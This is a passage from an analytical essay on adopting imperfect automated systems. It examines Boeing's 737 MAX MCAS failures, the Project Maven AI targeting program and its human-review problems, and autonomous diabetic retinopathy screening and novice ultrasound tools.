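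Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission by saying manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. Long manuals can bury important information, but Boeing was counting on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure, and they could do that more easily if they knew MCAS existed.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that manufacturers explain and justify to existing users any departure from an established design, because a confusing interface can mislead even highly trained pilots. NG pilots moving to the MAX were existing users in this sense.

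Some airlines wanted more training than Boeing wanted to provide. In June 2017 Forkner complained in a message that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, might need a simulator to fly the MAX. He talked at least one foreign airline out of simulator training, and later boasted about how much money such efforts saved Boeing.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure as they would other unwanted movements of the stabilizer. They could counter it with electric trim switches on the control column and then disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

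In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". In later documents, Boeing put a typical reaction at about four seconds but warned that one slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. The test shows that even a highly skilled pilot could take too long, though one slow response does not show that most pilots would. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, though no rule required it to.

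### The two accidents

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches or the stabilizer's movement.

The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

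The bad sensor reading triggered MCAS and set off false warnings that distracted the pilots who had to stop MCAS. Boeing admitted to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested such a combination of failures and alerts in the simulator before certification. Responding to one known fault in a test is much easier than sorting through several alarms. The Indonesian investigators added that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim.

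The crew also lacked a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which made up more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked. The alert would have directed the crew or the mechanics toward the real fault, though Boeing and the FAA did not consider it essential for safety.

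After the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted stabilizer movement. Neither named MCAS, though Boeing described it in a message to airlines a few days later. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and it proposed Level A training. The FAA warned on March 1 that Level A might not be enough.

Nine days later, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. The crew used the cutout switches, but they had left the engines at takeoff power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer wheel by hand. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. This crew had more information than Lion Air's and still could not recover, so a paragraph in the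 manual would probably not have been enough. Pilots also needed to practice the recovery at high speed, with the false alarms sounding.

### What else went wrong

The Indonesian investigators found serious faults in maintenance. A Florida company had refurbished the Lion Air sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. The mechanic who installed it in Denpasar should have caught the error in a test, but the photographs he offered as proof of his work showed a different aircraft. If the previous captain had reported using the cutout switches, the next crew would have had an important clue.

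Pilot performance also mattered. The Indonesian investigators listed the Lion Air crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication among the contributing factors. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed in 2022 that MCAS was part of the cause of the Ethiopian crash, but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Still, inexperience is a weak explanation for either accident. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500, though his first officer had only 207. In its guidance, the FAA also tells manufacturers not to rely on exceptional piloting skill to deal with a failure.

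The FAA had limited its own ability to find the design flaw. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, where employees judged compliance on the agency's behalf. It had first kept the safety analysis that covered MCAS, then delegated that too. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of these employees who responded perceived "undue pressure". The program's leaders were also in a hurry and kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Schedule pressure and delegation could have let a bad design through even if Boeing had never promised to avoid simulator training.

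It is also uncertain whether a simulator requirement would have prevented the crashes. In 2015 the FAA's training specialists listed six systems on the MAX that might need additional training, and thought some would require a simulator. MCAS was not on the list, so a course built around those systems might never have included an MCAS failure. The simulators also had problems, and one employee counted 180 discrepancy reports for a single machine in England.

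### Redesign and simulator training

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and others had done so. In November 2020, it allowed flights to resume once airlines had installed new software and met other conditions. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA also required the alert for disagreeing sensors to work, rewrote the emergency checklists, and required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, including on MCAS and on moving the stabilizer by hand.

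In the new design, software checks the sensors, a job Boeing had left to the crew. The FAA still required more training, since pilots must cope when the automation switches itself off.

Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020, reversing a position it had held for nearly a decade. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the training would add $5 billion to Boeing's costs (Schlangenstein, *Boeing faces $5 billion tab on 737 Max simulator training*). That is more than 12 times the most Boeing would have owed Southwest under the $1 million clause, though the estimate was not limited to one airline.

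Boeing paid heavily in the end, and airlines lost thousands of flights. But Southwest had negotiated compensation in case the MAX required extra training, and HeraldNet reports that Boeing paid it an initial $428 million for the grounding. The airlines that bought the MAX saved on training, while passengers and crews bore the risk of a crash without any such protection. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed, yet it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

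## Project Maven: targeting with fewer analysts

Project Maven is a US military program that uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Maven's models learned to recognize objects from large collections of labeled images, unlike Patriot and MCAS, which followed rules that engineers had written. Maven is also a more direct test of whether an organization will accept a less accurate system, because tests showed that the software made more mistakes than the analysts, and the military kept expanding it.

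Much of the public information about Project Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews. The program has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and praises its neutrality, but suggests that some sources may have given Manson a curated view.

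### What the software does and what people do

Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the program's main platform, the Maven Smart System. The platform puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike, such as schools and hospitals.

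A user can select a box, see which weapons are within reach, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models now let the user ask questions in plain English and search thousands of detections for patterns.

People still review the labels, choose the targets and approve the strikes, but they do less than they used to. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Manson described a decision process that involved a person at six points. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Military leaders often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but Manson points out that the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean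 only supervision.

### Early accuracy

The Pentagon wanted Maven in the field by the end of 2017. The team chose a special operations base in Somalia, partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. The models assessed each frame of video separately, so a box might appear around a truck in one frame, vanish in the next and then return. The models also marked far too many things. The analysts found the flickering distracting, and the base soon disconnected the software.

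The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. They had to decide whether to mark a person with a hollow box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. But Kraus, citing the book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

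Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure, citing a Defense One report that the algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. The two figures may measure different things. Manson's is the share of the software's detections that were correct. The magazine does not say whether its figure measures that or the share of real objects that the software found. A model that marks everything on the screen will find every vehicle, but most of its detections will be wrong. Manson also says that the technology was "extremely shonky" for years after the success in the bushes.

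The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (February 2024). *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes it as finding that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments. If the two tests used comparable images, Maven missed or misidentified 40% of objects, two and a half times the analysts' 16%. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often Maven marked something that wasn't there, so it doesn't show that Maven had improved from under 50% in Somalia.

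In the first of the Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in late 2020, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was a reasonable first test of whether the equipment worked, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and identifying it as a tank would be a mistake.

No accuracy figures for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rate. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government would not tell the public whether such systems work at all. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2024, so the old figures are a poor guide to Maven's current performance, and outsiders can't say whether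 it still makes more mistakes than a trained analyst.

### Twenty people or two thousand?

Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The Corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

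Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one of the exercises, but they wrote about how the military developed Maven and deliberately left out operational details. Their report does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled, the time each one took, or the share that were correct. The general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so speed and volume probably mattered a lot.

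The 2003 cell was also fighting a war against an enemy who hid, with civilians nearby, while the Corps was running exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. The two head counts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 worked inside the targeting cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. The 20 also exclude engineers at the companies that helped to develop Maven, of which there were at least 21.

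Some of the saving probably comes from gathering data automatically rather than from image recognition. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and only 3% analyzing it. If that was literally true, software that gathered all the data would let one person do the analysis of 33, even if people still examined every image. The Corps's claim implies a factor of about 100. An army could therefore get much of the benefit from a better database without losing any accuracy. Pentagon officials often praise this side of Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

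The comparison also doesn't show whether twenty novices could have done the same work with the software. The Corps is an elite unit, and colleagues described Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led its work on Maven, as one of the best artillerymen in the country. This expertise helped when the weather changed, because soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with the developers to improve it. People who relied on the yellow boxes to find tanks would have had trouble noticing the problem.

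The Army wants Maven to take less skill to operate. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a military news article from DVIDS, an officer in the Army's V Corps says that success depends on "reducing complexity at the user level" and that soldiers need not become AI experts. The article describes the aim as adding to soldiers' expertise rather than replacing soldiers.

### Searching more images with a less accurate system

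A system that misses a larger share of objects than an analyst can still find more in total, because it can search far more images. The following numbers are invented, except the success rates of 84% and 60%, which here mean the share of real objects found.

Suppose an army has 10,000 satellite images, and 100 of them each show one missile launcher. A team of analysts has time to examine 1,000 images. On average, 10 of those show a launcher, and the team finds 8.4 of them. If it also reports a launcher in 1% of the images without one, it raises about 10 false alarms.

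The software examines all 10,000 images and finds 60 launchers, about seven times as many as the team. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 5% of the 9,900 empty images, or 495 times. Then only 60 of its 555 detections, or 11%, are real. It raises so many more false alarms than the team because its false-alarm rate is five times as high and it examines ten times as many images.

The results then depend on what people do with the 555 detections:

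| Method | Images people examine | Launchers found | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team searches by hand | 1,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Software alone, or people approve everything | 0 | 60 | 495 |
| Software searches, full team checks every detection | 555 | 50 | 5 |
| Software searches, a tenth of the team checks what it has time for | 100 | 9 | 1 |

When the full team checks carefully, the army finds six times as many launchers as before and raises half as many false alarms. This is the best argument for using a less accurate detector. But it depends on the analysts' mistakes being unrelated to the software's, which is optimistic because a good decoy may fool both.

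The last row resembles the Corps's claim about staffing. The army cuts the team by 90%, and the remaining analysts still find as many launchers as the full team found by hand. The cut succeeds by that measure, but it leaves 455 detections unchecked, and 49 of them are real launchers that could fire at any moment. A commander who knows this will want the team to go faster. If the analysts respond by approving every detection, they find all 60 launchers but also send 495 false alarms to the people who choose weapons.

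### How carefully do people check?

Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions not to strike. For a cell of 20 people, that is 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. The actual rate may be lower, but it has been rising. According to Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterward, or one about every 17 seconds around the clock.

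Manson told GZERO that commanders still make the final decision but that their ability to verify the information behind it is eroding. CSIS is more optimistic. It describes human review of the labels as quick and straightforward. It also says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", though it offers no measurements of that quality.

An officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This resembles how Patriot crews approved whatever the software recommended, but one officer's description isn't enough to show that the reviews were careless. If the images showed obvious tanks in an open field, an expert could correctly confirm each one in a second or two. Judging the reviews would require knowing how often officers rejected a detection and how often they should have, and the military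 has published neither figure.

Even if the officer was right every time, there is reason for concern. An officer who has correctly accepted hundreds of detections in a row has little reason to study the next one closely, as the earlier models of checking would predict. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

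### Use in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. By early April, Central Command had reported striking more than 12,000 targets. It also said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Manson, who reported that the system was Maven, cautions that the number of strikes may not be due to AI. Armed forces usually prepare a list of targets long before a war begins, and the number of opening strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in position. She also noted in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims despite hitting so many targets.

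On February 28, 2026, an airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and in July members of Congress demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on October 23, leaving AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

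凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report summarizing US coverage from September, says Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

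Officials cited in the same report said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If this account is accurate, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never responsible for. A map can mark a school as off limits only if somebody has entered it as a school, so better image recognition would not necessarily have helped.

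Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be very good at finding disagreements between two databases, which is tedious work for people. But staff have to know which comparisons the software makes, or they may again assume that someone is doing a check when nobody is.

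### Reasons for accepting the risk

The military's strongest reason for using Maven is that often no analyst is available to do the work instead. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. Even a mediocre AI system can help the military when nobody else would review the images, just as it can help a rural clinic without a radiologist.

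The war in Ukraine gave the military evidence that Maven could be useful. After Russia invaded in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson says the software still wasn't good enough at that point, but supporters could now argue from experience that it helped.

Fear of falling behind is another motive. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The department tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, but in AI research the word usually means getting a system to do what people intend. On that reading, the strategy calls for fielding AI systems before the military is sure how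 they will behave.

The rest of the strategy puts this into practice. It calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and it includes a plan to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions. The published text does not require them to report error rates, so a military that follows these instructions will learn more about the benefits of speed than about its drawbacks.

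The strategy contradicts the lesson an adopter would draw from the Boeing case, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. An airline can ground its aircraft while the manufacturer fixes a fault, whereas an army at war may lose soldiers while it waits for better software. Whether delay or error does more harm depends on the enemy, the task and the place, so a general rule for the whole department cannot settle it. People around Maven made this distinction when they told Manson that an algorithm's miss at sea hits water, while a miss in a city hits civilians.

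Civilians would suffer most of the harm from a false alarm in a city, but they have no part in the decision to adopt the system. As in the earlier cost comparison, this makes a high error rate more acceptable to the adopter. Palantir also has a direct financial interest in the outcome. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for the platform and a related system.

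Supporters reply that AI will save civilians by recognizing them more reliably than tired people do. One Maven team member argued that it would have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, that killed ten civilians. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no sign that Maven reduced harm in its early use in Somalia, and reported that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The increase does not show that Maven caused the harm, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and was carrying out more of them, and the number of strikes that involved Maven is still classified.

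### Analysts who won't use it

By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But the military still has doubts about image recognition, according to Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images. She writes in *Sensing the Threat*, a 2026 paper, that US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on people to scan images by hand, although she considers the technology mature.

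The two claims are compatible, because a person can use Maven every day for its map and data without relying on its image recognition. The users and the skeptics may also be different people. Manson says Cukor fought largely to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people who conduct operations. Maven gives an operations officer a new capability, but it does part of an imagery analyst's job, so under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory we would expect more resistance from the analyst.

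Pierson thinks analysts worry about their value if machines see everything first. She also gives reasons that have little to do with protecting jobs. Analysts are personally responsible for judgments that may lead to an attack, and they have little official guidance on how to use a model's confidence score. Secrecy rules keep developers from the images they need to retrain their models. Approval procedures then prevent updates to each model while the enemy changes its camouflage. Targeting can also require more precision than an intelligence report, which may only need to identify an object as a tank. For targeting, it can matter legally and militarily whether the tank is a T-72 or a newer T-90.

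Pierson calls this caution "risk management embedded in tradecraft", and Maven's early history supports that description. The analysts in Somalia disconnected software that flickered and was usually wrong. They had the skill to recognize bad output and the independence to refuse it, and their refusal led the team to improve the product. Pierson argues that the same caution is now out of date, but her paper gives no error rates for current systems, so a reader can't tell whether today's analysts are rejecting a good tool or a bad one.

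She recommends making machine detection the default and requiring analysts to justify any scanning by hand. That would free analysts to study what an enemy's movements mean. It could also weaken their checks on the machine over time, because analysts learn what a disguised launcher looks like partly by searching for launchers. Hawley raised the same problem with Patriot. An agency that followed her advice would need another way to train its reviewers, such as regular practice on images with known answers.

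### Does cheaper prediction make judgment more valuable?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a way to think about the role of the remaining people. Their article *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in International Security, treats AI as a technology that makes prediction easy. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from data, such as labeling a blurry shape as a truck. A decision also requires data, an action to take, and judgment, which they define as deciding what matters and how much.

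Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI should make people more important in war. Their reasoning is that easier prediction will make the data and judgment used with it more valuable, just as cheaper cars raise the demand for roads. The two expect full automation to work where the data are good and the goal is clear, as in some logistics and maintenance. Most combat decisions lack good data, a clear goal, or both. They also expect enemies to attack an AI-dependent force by corrupting its data or confusing its aims.

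The launcher example illustrates this kind of judgment. With no human check, the software produces 495 false alarms for 60 real launchers, or about eight to one. Striking every detection makes sense only if destroying a launcher is worth more than eight times the harm of a mistaken strike. That might be true in an empty desert during a nuclear war, but it would be very hard to defend in a city. Better image recognition would lower the ratio, but someone would still have to decide how much a bystander's life counts against a launcher.

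Their argument is persuasive about what military organizations need, but those organizations may not get it. If judgment becomes more valuable, a sensible commander would give people more time for each difficult decision. Yet the figures officials like to quote describe fewer people handling more targets per day. Analysts may spend less time on each target because the software does the tedious part, leaving as much time for judgment as before, or the time for judgment may have shrunk too. The military could find out by recording how long reviewers spend on each detection and how often they reject one.

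Goldfarb and Lindsay also separate prediction from judgment more neatly than people at a screen can. An officer who wonders whether a box on the screen contains a rocket launcher or a farm truck is checking a prediction, which takes knowledge of both. If he cannot tell them apart, he may weigh the value of a strike carefully and still approve a strike on the wrong target.

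## Medical AI for users without specialist training

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a medical AI system whose results no expert has to confirm. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office can use it to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Project Maven, by contrast, had people confirm what the software found, even if they had only seconds to do it. IDx-DR's maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review.

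### From photograph to referral

Treatment for retinopathy works best early, when patients may have no symptoms. But fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). With IDx-DR, patients can have the exam at the office where they already go for diabetes care.

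The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Software checks the focus, color and exposure, and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the photographs fail, the operator gets up to three attempts, then widens the pupils with eye drops and tries again. Once the photographs pass, a second program searches them for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines the findings into a single result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy should see an eye specialist and the rest should come back in a year, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018).

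The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye. They had four hours of training in taking pictures, improving bad ones and submitting them to the system. They did not need to recognize retinopathy, so the training did not cover it.

### Is it worse than an eye specialist?

In 2017, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices. Of the 819 with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others whom it cleared) was 90.7%.

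The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, although an outside contractor locked the software and withheld the results from the company until the end. The published abstract describes the sensitivity of 87.2% as exceeding a target of 85%. With this sample size, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 82%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%.

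These figures compare IDx-DR with a much more thorough exam than most patients get. Certified photographers took wide stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned it for swelling. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin then graded the pictures by majority vote. No eye specialist examined the same patients in the usual way, so the trial cannot show whether IDx-DR does worse than a specialist would.

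Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the same grading scale identified. These results make it hard to assume that IDx-DR is worse than an ophthalmologist. They do not prove that it is better, because the studies had different patients and a specialist who flags fewer people may also raise fewer false alarms.

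Other systems have had more direct comparisons. One screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand and detected 91.4% of vision-threatening retinopathy cases, with a specificity of 95.4%. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, describes this accuracy as comparable to that of retina specialists reading the images. Measured accuracy also depends on the grading method used as the standard. In a Dutch study, IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% across methods.

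A specialist looking for retinopathy can also notice other eye diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The FDA authorized the system only to detect retinopathy and the swelling that goes with it, so these results did not count as errors. But a patient who hears that the eye test was negative may not realize that it didn't check for other diseases.

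### What would patients get otherwise?

The best argument for IDx-DR is that it gets people examined. In ACCESS, a randomized trial among young people with diabetes, every participant in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those given the usual referral and education. The effect can be smaller outside a trial. According to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, autonomous AI raised screening rates in a pediatric setting from 49% to 95%.

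A positive result helps only if the patient then sees someone who can treat the disease. In ACCESS, 64% of those with abnormal results did so, compared with 22% of the control group who went for an exam, but most of the control group had no abnormal result to worry about. In Rwanda, giving patients an immediate AI-supported result raised attendance at referral appointments to 51.5%, from 39.6% among those who waited for a person to grade their images. A US study covered in the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found follow-up rates of 35.5% with AI and 12% without. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

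This example shows when a screening test that misses some disease still helps. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 have retinopathy that needs attention. The AI flags 87% of the people with the disease and 9% of those without it, close to the trial's results. As in ACCESS, 64% of the people it flags go on to a specialist. For simplicity, the example assumes that all the photographs are usable and that the specialist recognizes every case.

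| What the clinic does | Specialist appointments used | Cases a specialist finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refers everyone, and 22% go | 220 | 22 |
| Refers everyone, and 50% go | 500 | 50 |
| Refers everyone, and 80% go | 800 | 80 |
| Screens everyone with AI, and 64% of those flagged go | 108 | 56 |

The AI misses 13 cases, and another 31 people with the disease ignore the referral. Even so, the clinic finds more disease than if half its patients went straight to a specialist, and it uses about a fifth as many appointments. Referring everyone finds more cases only if more than about 56% of them go (87% detected × 64% attending). A less accurate specialist wouldn't change this threshold, because a specialist makes the final diagnosis either way.

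The total doesn't show that some patients are worse off. Someone who never misses an appointment gains only convenience from the AI, and faces a 13% chance that it will miss disease the specialist would have found. The loss is probably smaller than 13% suggests, because IDx-DR mostly missed milder cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 after adding those whose swelling appeared on a scan. Another test a year later could catch a missed case, although whatever made it hard to see may still be there.

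The system's use has grown slowly. The manufacturer reports that it is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. But under 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review.

Researchers have counted completed exams far more often than cases of disease missed in routine use. Missed cases are harder to count because a patient with a negative result has no reason to see a specialist. If a doctor finds retinopathy two years later, it may have developed after the test. A clinic could estimate its miss rate by having an expert review a random sample of negative results, though this would use some of the expert time the clinic had saved.

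Sometimes the alternative to medical AI is a general practitioner rather than no care. The Australian university UNSW (2025) describes 384 trials in which simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina consulted ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot. It diagnosed 77.3% correctly, outperforming primary care providers in China, but ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate drugs in 57.8%. A poor rural clinic that adopted it might miss less disease but leave patients with bills they could not pay, which a comparison of diagnoses alone would not show.

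### Ultrasound by novices

Ultrasound is harder to simplify than eye photography, because the operator has to find the right view by moving a probe over the body. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (2021), Narang and colleagues gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience software that guided them in moving the probe. Each nurse scanned the hearts of 30 patients. Cardiologists judged 98.8% of the 240 scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

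The software replaced the skill needed to take the scans, but cardiologists still made the diagnosis. The clinic in the opening section that sends every result to a specialist works the same way. This arrangement does not help a hospital that has no one to read the scans.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (2024), Stringer and colleagues tested pregnancy-dating software in Zambia and North Carolina. Novices swept an inexpensive probe across the woman's abdomen without having to interpret the image, and the software estimated the age of the fetus. The main comparison covered pregnancies from 14 weeks to just under 28 weeks. The software's average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers who measured the fetus themselves. The software came within a week of the true age in 90.7% of cases, and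 the sonographers did so in 92.5%.

If this result holds up in ordinary clinics, a novice can date a pregnancy almost as accurately as a sonographer. Where there is no sonographer, the usual alternative is to count from the mother's last period, whose date she may not remember exactly. But the novice's scan does not replace everything a sonographer does, since an accurate date does not show whether the placenta is in a dangerous position.

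### Autor's case for spreading expertise

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI could let many more people do work now reserved for highly trained professionals. He thinks earlier computers did the opposite by making information easier to get, which raised the value of the doctors and lawyers who make decisions with it, and by replacing many of the clerks and production workers in the middle of the labor market. If AI can support judgment as well as supply information, workers with less training could take on some of those decisions. Medical care would become cheaper, and these workers would have better jobs.

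Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. He mostly credits new training programs, certification and changes in the law, which nurses won despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records also helped. The example shows that people can do part of a doctor's job without a doctor's training, but it is only weak evidence that AI can shorten that training much further.

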